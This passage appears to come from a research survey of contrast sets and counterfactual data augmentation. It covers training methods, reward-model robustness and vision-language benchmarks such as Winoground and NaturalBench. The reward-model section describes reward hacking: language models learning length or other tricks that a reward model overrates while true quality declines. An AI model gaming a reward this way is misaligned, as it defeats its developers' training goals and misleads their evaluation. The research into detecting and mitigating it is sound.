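| Originals and revisions | 82.0% | 88.7% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 87.4% |
| With gradient loss | 83.8% | 91.2% | 81.6% | 65.4% | 88.8% |

The revisions account for most of the improvement, and the gradient loss adds 0.8 to 2.5 points. When the researchers paired reviews at random instead of with their own revisions, accuracy on film reviews fell to about 50%, so the method depends on correct pairing.

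The evidence from natural language inference is weaker. Adding revisions lowered accuracy on MultiNLI from 46.0% to 42.4%, and the gradient loss raised it to 46.8%. But using the loss with random pairs gave 45.7%, so most of the recovery did not depend on correct pairing. The models were also simple and never exceeded 45% on original SNLI items, whereas BERT had reached 72.2% with a similar number of original examples.

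### Instance bundles

Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, make related questions compete for each answer. One of their bundles comes from a passage about two groups of plants, Marsilea, with about 65 species, and Brabejum, with one. The first question asks which has more species and the second which has less. With invented probabilities, a model's answers before and after training might look like this:

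| Question | Marsilea, before | Brabejum, before | Marsilea, after | Brabejum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More species? | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Less species? | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The ordinary loss for the first question is −log 0.70 = 0.36, which looks acceptable. The contrastive loss asks instead how strongly the answer "Marsilea" belongs to the first question rather than the second:

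contrastive loss = −log [P(Marsilea | more) ÷ (P(Marsilea | more) + P(Marsilea | less))]

Before training, the loss is −log (0.70 ÷ 1.30) = 0.62. A model that treated "more" and "less" the same would have a loss of 0.69, so this one barely distinguishes them. After training, the loss is −log (0.70 ÷ 0.80) = 0.13, although the model's answer to the first question hasn't changed. For "Brabejum", the same calculation gives 0.51 before training and 0.22 after.

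The contrastive loss can't replace the ordinary one, because it depends only on ratios of probabilities. Probabilities of 0.007 and 0.001 would also give a loss of 0.13, but the model would then nearly always produce some third answer. Dua and colleagues therefore add the two losses with equal weight.

They also tested a version in which the answers compete for each question, and unlikelihood training, which only lowers the probability of the wrong answer. The model was T5. The ROPES training data already contained pairs of nearly identical questions, so the method needed no new examples there. For HotpotQA questions that compare two things, a program made the second question, for example by replacing "more" with "less".

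| Training | ROPES, development set | ROPES, consistency | ROPES, official test | HotpotQA, consistency | HotpotQA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.7% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.2% | 70.8% |
| Extra questions, shuffled | – | – | – | 76.7% | 73.9% |
| Unlikelihood | 68.3% | 55.6% | 58.6% | 85.4% | 74.3% |
| Answers compete | 74.5% | 62.1% | 59.5% | 85.7% | 75.7% |
| Questions compete | 76.6% | 64.7% | 60.5% | 87.3% | 77.1% |

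The gain on ROPES was 10.9 points on the development set but only 3.8 on the official test, whose questions differ more from the training data. Consistency rose about as much as expected from the higher accuracy, and relative consistency was already at its maximum before the contrastive training. On HotpotQA, shuffled extra questions gave about half of the gain in test accuracy. The same program made the training pairs and the pairs used to measure consistency on HotpotQA, so part of the increase in consistency may reflect the model's familiarity with that program's edits.

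A model can also use the pairing without contrastive training. Given a comparison question, a program can write the opposite question and force the model to assign a different answer to each. This raised the ordinary model's F1 score on HotpotQA comparisons from 79 to 85.5, almost the same as contrastive training alone (85.8). Combining the two methods raised the score to 90.1.

Contrastive training needs good bundles. Quoref has no natural pairs, so Dua and colleagues used wrong answers sampled from the model. These were mostly garbled versions of the model's top answer, and the score rose only from 84.8 to 85.0. Johnson and Marasović later tried contrastive training on two kinds of edits in CondaQA, a dataset of questions about negation. Combining it with the ordinary loss raised consistency by at most 3.1 points, or six pairs out of 196.

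### Models that notice only the edited words

Using the pairs more strictly could worsen a known weakness. The gradient loss penalises a model for using anything the editor left unchanged, including evidence the editor could have changed. In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) call the resulting neglect of unedited evidence "myopia" and look for training constraints that reduce it.

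Like Joshi and He, they use a linear model. Let *E*, *U* and *R* be the strengths of the edited robust features, the unedited robust features and the spurious features. The cosine of the angle between a classifier and the ideal one, which is 1 for a perfect match, is

trained on originals: √[(*E* + *U*) ÷ (*E* + *U* + *R*)]

trained on CAD: √[*E* ÷ (*E* + *U*)]

In the corrected version of Joshi and He's model, training on CAD works as well as training on the original data if the spurious features are as strong as all the robust ones combined and editors change half of the robust signal. Both classifiers then score 0.71. A weighted average of the classifiers scores 0.82 because it keeps some of the unedited robust evidence, although it also keeps some spurious evidence.

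Fan and colleagues pursue this compromise with two penalties:

- **Across the dataset:** the first penalty treats originals and revisions as two separate sources. It multiplies the model's outputs by a number *w* and adds up (change in loss ÷ change in *w*)² for the two sources, measured at *w* = 1. The penalty is zero only if making the model more or less confident would not help on either source.
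- **Within each pair:** the second splits the model's internal representation of a text into a part that affects the answer and a part *h* that does not. It then adds |*h*(original) − *h*(revision)|², so that the two texts differ only in the part that affects the answer.

In the paper's linear model, the first penalty treats unedited robust features the same way as spurious ones, since both predict one label in the originals and the opposite label in the revisions. The method still helped, possibly because real editors vary, and one may change evidence that another leaves alone.

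With the human revisions, the penalties raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on three other sources of reviews from 91.6% to 93.0%, and on MultiNLI from 71.0% to 72.7%. The largest gain, 5.9 points, came with machine-made revisions. Some of the smaller gains are uncertain. BERT's average on reviews rose from 88.4% to 90.1%, but a shorter account of the work, *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), gives 89.0% as the starting point.

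One error illustrates this myopia. A positive film review included the line "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". RoBERTa trained on the original data classified it as positive with 99% confidence. When trained on CAD, the model narrowly classified it as negative, apparently because of the word "predictable". With the two penalties, it classified the review as positive with 78% confidence. Workers reverse a review mainly by swapping words, so CAD gives models little training on constructions such as "predictable, but".

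### Comparisons at equal data cost

All three studies compare their method with plain training on the same examples, so neither side of the comparison uses more data. None of the studies tests its method against the other two, so they don't show whether gradient supervision, contrastive losses or Fan's penalties make the best use of a given set of pairs.

Teney and colleagues found that, on film reviews, gradient supervision beat training on an equal number of original examples. Fan and colleagues found the same for their penalties. In their longer paper, even plain CAD usually beat the original examples, including for RoBERTa on natural language inference, where Joshi and He had earlier found the reverse. These comparisons fix the number of examples rather than the budget. A revision can cost more than a new example, so the comparisons don't settle whether the pairs are worth buying.

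### When the editor guesses the context

Pairing can also fail because the right revision depends on facts that the text doesn't reveal. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, consider edits that should leave the label unchanged. The task is to predict whether a product review is helpful, and the reviewer's opinion of the product should not matter. In their example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic:

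| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | positive tone | negative tone |
| Sarcastic | neutral tone | positive tone |

An editor must rewrite a positive review as if the reviewer had held the opposite opinion. The most likely author is a sincere fan, so the editor writes a negative version. But a sarcastic critic could also have written the review, in which case the counterfactual would be neutral. An editor who always assumes the most likely author never writes the neutral version, so a model can learn to treat positive and negative reviews alike and still treat neutral ones differently.

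Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing the context never imposes more invariance than is needed but can impose too little. They recommend giving editors several plausible contexts. They ran no experiments, and their review example works only if the training data contain no neutral reviews. An editor starting from a neutral review would know that its author was a sarcastic fan and would write a positive version, which would supply the missing link. Their proof relies on a different example.

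### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers where a judge preferred one, then use the scores to train the language model or to pick the best of several answers. If the preferred answers tended to be longer, the reward model may reward length itself, and a language model trained on its scores will learn to write long answers, which is known as reward hacking.

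*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that combines two kinds of added pairs. For the first kind, Gemini 2.0 Flash names five qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse, which gives pairs with a known winner. The second kind are ties, which teach the reward model what to ignore. The researchers make most of the ties without rewriting, by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question, so that both are equally useless however they differ in length or style.

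If Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's, and σ(Δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ)) is the predicted probability that the first is better, then

loss for a pair whose first answer is better = −log σ(Δ)

loss for a tie = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

With equal scores, both losses are 0.69. With a gap of 2, the first falls to 0.13 and the second rises to 1.13. Training adds them together. (The published formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward the model for separating ties.)

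The table compares Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that builds extra pairs from answers to other questions. All three use Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each cell gives two accuracies, the first for a model that scores each answer separately and the second for one that takes both answers together and picks the better one.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 74.6% / 74.6% | 74.8% / 75.2% | 74.0% / 74.0% |
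| RewardBench | 79.1% / 81.2% | 83.5% / 82.5% | 85.5% / 87.8% |
| reWordBench | 61.5% / 60.0% | 65.7% / 64.7% | 69.8% / 72.7% |

RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench alters RewardBench items with changes meant to preserve their meaning, such as adding typos or irrelevant code. As with CAD on film reviews, accuracy rose on other sources and fell slightly on the original one. Safety improved most, by 11 to 12 points over RRM, but the model that scores each answer separately lost 3.3 points on the hardest chat questions. Every version with ties beat a version with only the quality-changing pairs.

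Crome and RRM train on similar amounts of data, about 3.5 times the original 60,000 pairs. But Crome first generates about ten times the original amount and keeps the pairs that are difficult for an ordinary reward model, so its data takes more compute to make. The strength of the model that writes the edits also matters. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench.

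Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to choose among 32 answers. GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better 45% of the time and RRM's better 22% of the time, with ties in the rest. The researchers did not train a language model on Crome's scores. That would have been a harder test, because training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model overrates.

Later methods make the edits in different ways or do without them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) targets specific known biases, partly because Joshi and He had found that untargeted edits lack variety. *DynaCF* (2026) changes surface cues with fixed rules instead of a language model. *HARVE* (2026) needs no further training because it alters the final layer that produces the score. Across eight reward models, it beat fine-tuning on the kinds of reward hacking it targeted.

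Correcting a reward model's known faults may not be enough once a language model is trained on its scores. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a language model on a reward model's scores, identified the tricks it had learned, and built a new reward model from data that targeted them. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one. When they trained a language model on the new scores, results on a separate benchmark rose at first and then declined while the reward kept climbing. Most of the tricks this language model learned were new.

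## Image and caption pairs for vision-language models, 2022 to 2026

In 2020, experts wrote contrast sets for NLVR2 by changing either the sentence or one of the photographs. Some later tests of vision-language models, which process images and text together, vary both. They pair two similar images with two similar captions, each true of only one image, so a model can't succeed by judging the captions alone. Several larger test sets lacked this safeguard, so programs could solve them without access to the images.

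### How CLIP scores a caption

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. To get the similarity of a caption and an image, CLIP multiplies each number in one list by the corresponding number in the other and adds up the products.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images. Each training step takes a batch of them and adjusts the image and text encoders so that each image scores higher with its own caption than with the others in the batch. The other captions usually describe something unrelated, so CLIP can match a photo of a horse eating grass just by finding the caption that mentions a horse and grass. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, could do this just as well, although it couldn't tell "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating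 the horse".

A model can do well on standard tests without using word order or the layout of the image, because the tests ask it to find the right caption among many unrelated ones. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of every caption in two such tests. In a separate experiment, they cut the images into as many as nine pieces and shuffled those. Most models' scores fell only slightly.

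### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a test that a bag-of-words model cannot pass, because each item has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The format comes from Winograd schemas. Four experts assembled the 400 items using pictures from the Getty Images library.

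A model gives each item four similarities. If *s*₀₁ is the similarity of caption 0 and image 1, and caption 0 belongs with image 0, the three scores require:

- **Text score** (the right caption for each image): *s*₀₀ > *s*₁₀ and *s*₁₁ > *s*₀₁
- **Image score** (the right image for each caption): *s*₀₀ > *s*₀₁ and *s*₁₁ > *s*₁₀
- **Group score:** all four inequalities

If the similarities are random numbers, each of the two comparisons in the text score comes out right half the time. The comparisons involve different numbers, so chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The same holds for the image score. For the group score, both correct pairings must score higher than both incorrect ones. The highest two of the four similarities are equally likely to be any of six pairs, and only one of those pairs is right, so chance is 1/6.

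| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| UNITER (large) | 38.0% | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| VinVL | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| FLAVA | 32.3% | 20.5% | 14.3% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

None of the models in the 2022 study beat chance on the image or group score. An example with invented similarities shows how a model can do worse than chance:

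| | Image 0 | Image 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 0 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Caption 1 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

This model gives the right caption the higher similarity for each image, so it passes the text score. But it gives image 1 the higher similarity with both captions, perhaps because image 1 is a clearer photo, so it fails the image and group scores. Thrush and colleagues infer a similar bias toward one image from items whose two images come from the same photo series. Most models had a group score of zero on those items.

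The human scores come from crowd workers who saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. At least ten workers judged each pair, and the similarity score was the share who said yes. This setup probably understates human ability, because some captions are acceptable for both images and only a comparison shows which fits better. For example, all ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" both for a child looking through the glass and for a child holding it at their side.

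### What else makes Winoground hard

Some Winoground items are hard for reasons other than word order. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) found 38 items that depend on a small or blurred detail, 56 with an unusual image and 50 with unusual wording, such as "the water rests below the sail". Some items need outside knowledge, for example that lizards are cold-blooded and polar bears warm-blooded. Others hardly test how words combine, because the shared words change meaning between the two captions, as in "fishing for compliments". That left 171 items with none of these complications. The models did poorly on those too, so the extra difficulties explain only some of the failures.

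The researchers also had each model rank all 800 captions for each image. CLIP placed the correct caption in its top two 47.9% of the time, and LXMERT did so only 6.9% of the time. A model that couldn't distinguish twin captions could still succeed by ranking both at the top, so the models often had trouble matching the image to either twin.

To test whether the difficulty lay in reading the captions, Diwan and colleagues added paraphrases, so that the twin captions no longer shared all their words. CLIP's group score barely moved, from 9.5% to 9.75%. For LXMERT and UNITER, a simple classifier using the model's internal representations separated the paraphrases of one caption from those of its twin more than 80% of the time. These models represented the difference between the captions but could not connect it to the images. The evidence for CLIP is weaker, because the same kind of classifier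 succeeded only 3.5% of the time, though a more complex one beat chance by about ten points. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) later gave the same diagnosis for CLIP.

Part of the problem can still lie in how models read the captions. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested text-only models on image descriptions. Even models trained to compare meanings had trouble recognising that a paraphrase was closer in meaning to the original than a description that used similar words but changed an attribute or relation.

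### ARO and the return of blind shortcuts

Winoground is too small to measure particular skills precisely, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 items. One part reverses a relation, turning "the horse is eating the grass" into "the grass is eating the horse". Another swaps attributes, turning "the crouched cat and the open door" into "the open cat and the crouched door". Guessing gives 50% on both. On attributes, the model BLIP scored 88% and CLIP scored 62%. On relations, most models were near or below chance. Given a photo of a horse eating grass, BLIP gave the reversed caption a probability of 81%.

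Each ARO item pairs one image with a true and a false caption, but includes no second image that matches the false caption. The false caption can also be implausible, such as one that describes grass eating a horse. A program can therefore choose correctly without seeing the image by picking the more plausible caption, much as hypothesis-only classifiers could label many SNLI examples without the premise. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that such blind programs outperformed the best vision-language models on existing benchmarks of this kind. For their own benchmark, they used language models to write fluent, sensible false captions, then filtered the items to reduce the remaining biases. Recent training methods helped much less on the new items than earlier tests had suggested.

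SugarCrepe also had clues that let a model pick the true caption without seeing the image. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 benchmarks and found that a model trained only on text averaged 82.3% on SugarCrepe, against 72.9% for CLIP. One clue was length, because some false captions add a detail to the true one and longer texts tend to be less probable. On items with an added attribute, the language model LLaMA 2 gave the true caption the higher probability 93.6% of the time. When the researchers corrected for the number of tokens, this fell to 51.6%. Another clue was style, because the true captions came from COCO, a well-known image collection. Further training on COCO captions raised the text-only model's average from 78.8% to 82.3%.

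The filter had removed only some of the clues. A model that Hsieh and colleagues had used for filtering scored 52.7%, close to chance, but three other text-only models scored 67.8% to 79.5%.

These results do not show that CLIP itself relied on the clues. On items with an added attribute, CLIP scored 68.2%, while the text-only model scored 98.8% before it had seen any COCO captions. But a model fine-tuned on similar false captions could easily learn such clues, and its higher score would look like better understanding.

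Udandarao and colleagues recommend measures like Winoground's group score, which a blind program always fails.

### What training on false captions teaches

Yuksekgonul and colleagues had proposed fixing CLIP's training by adding reordered, false versions of the captions to each batch. CLIP then had to use word order to find the true caption, and its results on relations and attributes improved. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, suspected that such training had taught models a simpler rule, that any change to a caption makes it false. For a photo of brown grass, three versions of CLIP gave these similarities:

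| Caption | Original CLIP | Trained with false captions | Trained with false and true edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "blue grass" (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" (true) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

The original CLIP was insensitive to the false edit and ranked "blue grass" above "brown grass". Training with false captions corrected this order but made the model oversensitive, so it ranked "chestnut grass" last.

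To measure the problem, Kamath and colleagues added a second true caption to 56,191 items from ARO and another benchmark. Some use a synonym, such as "near" for "next to". Others change the word order but keep the meaning, as in "the open door and the crouched cat". A model had to score both true captions above the false one, which people did 99% of the time. CLIP's accuracy fell by 12.9% (14.9% according to the paper's introduction), and the accuracy of versions trained with false captions fell by up to 38.7%. Part of the drop comes from the stricter rule, since guessing succeeds half the time with two captions and a third of the time with three. The stricter rule doesn't explain why some of the versions trained with false captions lost so much more than CLIP.

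Training with 591,753 edited captions that were still true, alongside the false ones, kept most of the earlier gains and improved results on the new captions. But each type of true edit, whether reordering or synonym substitution, helped only with captions edited the same way. Joshi and He had seen similarly narrow learning from some of the edits to SNLI.

### NaturalBench

Newer vision-language models can answer questions about images, but many tests of this ability also include questions that can be answered without seeing the image. *NaturalBench* (2024) gives the example "Is there a black giraffe in the image?", to which anyone can guess the answer is no. The paper also reports that GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on questions from six benchmarks without the images, sometimes matched a model fine-tuned with the images.

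Each NaturalBench item has two images and two questions, and each question has a different answer for each image, so a program that ignores the images can't get any question right for both. The researchers searched for similar captioned photos that CLIP and other image-text matching models confused, had ChatGPT write questions from the captions, and kept the questions on which two people agreed. The benchmark has 7,600 question-image combinations in English and 2,400 in Chinese and Hindi.

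Group accuracy counts an item as correct only if all four answers are right, which random guessing achieves for 1/16 of yes/no items. If a model's errors were independent, its group accuracy would be its single-answer accuracy to the fourth power, which the last column shows.

| | Single answers | All four right | Expected from unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
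| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9% | 14.8% | 22.5% |

LLaVA and GPT-4o have lower group accuracy than their single-answer accuracy implies, which fits the researchers' finding that many models repeat an answer whatever the image shows. For o3 and Gemini, group accuracy is about as high as expected, so the stricter group scoring explains why o3 trails people by 37 points when it trails them by only 11 on single answers. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

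The way the researchers selected items may also have lowered some scores. LLaVA-1.5 and many other models in the study use a version of CLIP to process images, and CLIP had already confused many of these photos. The RoBERTa models used to collect ANLI had a similar disadvantage when tested on it.

Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) tested 11 smaller open models in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*. The best on NaturalBench, InternVL-3.0, got 79.8% of individual answers right, while its successor, InternVL-3.5, got only 71.4%. InternVL-3.0 also chose the correct description 93.2% of the time in a multiple-choice test of negation. When it had to judge each option separately, accepting the right one and rejecting the rest, it succeeded only 54.1% of the time. A model can therefore do well on multiple-choice questions and still tend to accept false descriptions.

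Other benchmarks still commonly include questions that models can answer without the image. *DatBench* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) reports that these make up as much as 70% of some evaluations.

### Do the group scores understate ability?

To test whether answer habits lower a model's score, NaturalBench adjusted each model's threshold for choosing an answer so that it gave each of the two possible answers exactly twice per item. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. Part of this gain comes from the constraint, which raises chance accuracy from 1/16 to 1/6. NaturalBench acknowledges that the adjustment departs from the original task of answering one question about one image.

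Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, make a broader case against the group score. They count a Winoground item as correct if the right pairing has the higher total similarity:

*s*₀₀ + *s*₁₁ > *s*₀₁ + *s*₁₀

In the earlier example the totals are 0.63 and 0.60, so the model now passes. If an image raises the similarity of both captions by the same amount, both totals rise by that amount and the result doesn't change. There are two possible pairings, so chance is 1/2.

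The table gives the group score, then the matching score, on Winoground and two similar tests. SigLIP is the same type of model as CLIP. For GPT-4.1, the similarity is based on the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes.

| Test | CLIP | SigLIP | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 7.3% / 60.0% | 10.3% / 67.0% | 69.8% / 91.4% |
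| MMVP-VLM | 5.2% / 72.6% | 23.0% / 81.5% | 68.2% / 88.5% |
| ColorSwap | 12.0% / 77.7% | 30.3% / 88.0% | 91.1% / 97.4% |

GPT-4.1's ordinary group score of 69.8% on Winoground was already well above the previous best, 58.75%.

CLIP's 60% on Winoground is ten points above chance, and with 400 items, luck would rarely add more than five. CLIP's similarities therefore contain some information that the group score did not show about which caption belongs to which image. The amount is small, since a model that could identify the right pairing for a fifth of the items and chose at random on the rest would also score 60%.

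GPT-4.1's matching score of 91.4% on Winoground is slightly below human performance on the same measure, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as the first result above human performance. They compare it with a human group score of 85.5%, which counts only items that pass both the text score and the image score. Any item that passes either one also passes the matching score, because adding the two inequalities in either score gives the matching inequality. People passed the text score on 89.5% of items, the image score on 88.5% and both on 85.5%, so they passed at least one on 89.5 + 88.5 − 85.5 = 92.5%. Their matching score is therefore at least 92.5%.

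Matching also lets a model use the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images. Someone searching a photo library with a single caption can't use that fact, and an image that scores too high with every caption would keep appearing in the results. This fault lowers the image score but cancels out in the matching score. Leivada and colleagues had raised a similar objection to testing grammar with pairs of sentences. The matching score still protects against blind programs, because their similarities depend only on the caption and the two totals are therefore always equal.

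Zhu and colleagues then use the matchings to train the model on the test items, without gold labels:

1. The model finds the best pairing in each group and the margin by which it beats the alternative.
2. The researchers keep the pairings with the largest margins, at first about 15 to 30% of the groups.
3. They fine-tune the model as if those pairings were correct.
4. They lower the required margin and repeat, until the training covers nearly all the groups.

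This raised SigLIP's matching score on Winoground from 67.0% to 72.5%. Its score on MMVP-VLM rose from 81.5% to 89.4%, slightly above GPT-4.1's. The comparison is uneven because SigLIP, unlike GPT-4.1, had trained on the test images and captions.

The method does not depend entirely on small groups. When the researchers put all of Winoground's images and captions into one large matching problem, SigLIP found 44.4% of the correct pairs before the extra training and 46.8% after it. The training also raised accuracy on tests in which each item has one image and several captions, by as much as 85.7% of its starting value on WhatsUp. On these tests the matching score is identical to the ordinary one, so the gains can't come from more lenient scoring.

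## Large language models on contrast sets, 2023 to 2026

Large language models have nearly closed the gap on edited film reviews, but in tests up to 2026 they still lost accuracy when an edit reversed a premise or made a familiar solution method wrong. They handle paraphrases, which leave the answer unchanged, much better, and the strongest models also handle new numbers in a familiar problem. The remaining failures have several possible causes, only some of which are faults in the models.

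### Negation in Wikipedia passages

For *CONDAQA*, Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) had 36 crowd workers choose Wikipedia passages that contain a negation and edit each one in three ways. The first edit paraphrases the negated statement, for example by replacing "uncommon" with "rare". The second changes what the negation applies to. In a sentence about narrators whom Sunni scholars trust and Shia reject, a worker swapped "Sunni" and "Shia". The third reverses the negation, so that what the passage denied is now true. The workers then wrote questions about what the negated statement implies and answered them for all four versions of the passage. The second edit changed 70.6% of the answers, and the third changed 77.7%.

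The table gives each model's accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly for both the original and one edited passage, and the share it answered correctly for all four passages. UnifiedQA is a three-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned on CondaQA. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, had only eight or nine solved examples in its prompt.

| | Accuracy | Paraphrase | Changed scope | Reversed negation | All four |
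|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.9% | 93.7% | 86.5% | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 73.3% | 72.8% | 55.7% | 57.2% | 42.2% |
| InstructGPT | 60.9% | 63.9% | 36.4% | 34.0% | 20.3% |
| InstructGPT, reasoning first | 66.3% | 64.3% | 45.1% | 44.9% | 27.3% |
| Question only | 52.3% | 48.2% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 11.8% |

The question-only model still passes 11.8% of the groups because in some of them the correct answer never changes.

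When UnifiedQA was right about the original passage, it was also right about 91.0% of the scope edits that preserved the answer, but only 63.2% of those that changed it. A model that gave the same answers regardless of the edits would score 100% and 0%, so UnifiedQA handled many of the changes but failed on many others. Writing out its reasoning raised InstructGPT's scores by 9 points on changed scope and 11 points on reversed negation, which usually require a new answer, but hardly affected its score on paraphrases.

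CondaQA is still in use. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) uses it as the main test of its training methods and also reports the share of groups in which every answer is correct.

### Edited questions without a passage

Each CondaQA item includes a passage containing the evidence, but in open-domain question answering a system has to find the evidence, so an edited question must have a true answer in the real world. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected 3,343 such questions in *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions*. One edit changed "Who wrote the music for the national anthem?" (John Stafford Smith) to "Who wrote the lyrics for the national anthem?" (Francis Scott Key).

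InstructGPT wrote 2,293 of the questions. The researchers discarded any that differed from the original question by more than three words, that a classifier labeled as a paraphrase of it, or that had the same answer. If Google's highlighted answer didn't match InstructGPT's, crowd workers looked up the answer. The other 1,050 questions came from AmbigQA, an earlier dataset in which people had made vague questions more specific.

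All the original questions came from the training data of the system under test. The system combined a retriever called DPR, which selects passages from Wikipedia, with a model that reads them and answers. It was not a large language model. It answered about 63% of the original training questions correctly and 43% of ordinary test questions, but only 20 to 25% of the edited ones. About 70% of the passages it retrieved for an edited question were also retrieved for the original.

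The edited questions may also be harder to answer. Keyword search is a useful comparison because it involves no training, so its results can't come from matching an edited question to a memorized one. The table shows how often the top five passages contained the answer.

| Retriever | Ordinary test questions | InstructGPT's edits | AmbigQA's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 45.3% | 42.7% | 34.2% |
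| DPR | 70.0% | 57.3% | 50.0% |

On InstructGPT's edits, keyword search lost 2.6 points and DPR lost 12.7, so most of DPR's loss probably comes from its insensitivity to small changes. On AmbigQA's edits, keyword search lost 11.1 points and DPR lost 20.0, so harder questions could explain about half of DPR's loss.

Zhang and colleagues also trained DPR to represent a question and its edited version differently. When the system read five passages, its accuracy rose from 25.8% to 26.7% on InstructGPT's edits and from 19.7% to 21.8% on AmbigQA's. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall, but most of the gap remained.

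### The 2020 contrast sets with newer models

The Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a broad comparison from 2022, included the IMDb and BoolQ contrast sets, although its main robustness tests used automatic edits that preserve meaning. Gupta and colleagues later tested Google's 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model on the 2020 contrast sets. They left out the parsing set because prompting gave poor results on it, and added CondaQA. Each prompt contained an instruction and eight solved examples.

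Flan-T5 did far better on the original items alone than on whole contrast sets. Its consistency was well above the 2020 scores on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb, but only the IMDb result was high. On BoolQ and DROP, accuracy had improved since 2020 without a matching rise in consistency. The newer Llama 2 and Tülu 2 were less consistent than Flan-T5 on average.

Asking Flan-T5 to write out its reasoning did not raise consistency on any of the sets. Sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer helped only on MC-TACO and MATRES. But InstructGPT had gained 7 points on CondaQA from reasoning. The two models differed in size and training, so the results don't show that reasoning is useless for contrast sets. Neither model was trained specifically to work through problems at length, as later reasoning models are.

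In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each edited set, the table gives the best model's accuracy on that set and on ordinary test items.

| Edited items | Ordinary items | Edited items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, experts' edits | 96.0% | 95.7% | 0.3 |
| IMDb, crowd workers' edits | 96.6% | 94.5% | 2.1 |
| SNLI, crowd workers' edits | 92.1% | 82.9% | 9.2 |
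| BoolQ, experts' edits | 89.2% | 79.3% | 9.9 |

Choosing the best model for each set makes the drops look smaller than they would for a typical model, but they still differed clearly between tasks. The loss on the experts' IMDb edits, which was 9.6 points for BERT in 2020, had almost disappeared, while the loss on BoolQ had only shrunk from 15 points to about 10.

The SNLI loss may come partly from the training data. Gupta and colleagues also trained an 11-billion-parameter model on WANLI, a newer NLI dataset that they consider better made. Its accuracy was not substantially lower on the SNLI revisions than on its ordinary test items, where it was only 78.3%.

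### An edited twin in the prompt

*DecodingTrust* put an item's edited twin in the prompt as a labeled example, then asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 about the item itself. A model that copied the label from the most similar example would always be wrong. For instance, the prompt might label "The electrician at those hills is Mitchell" as containing no adjective, and the model would then have to decide whether "The unattractive electrician at those hills is Mitchell" contains one. Each table cell gives accuracy with no examples, then with only the twin.

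| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, revised premises | 74% / 90% | 90% / 89% |
| SNLI, revised hypotheses | 75% / 88% | 90% / 90% |
| Does the sentence contain an adjective? | 55% / 100% | 81% / 99% |
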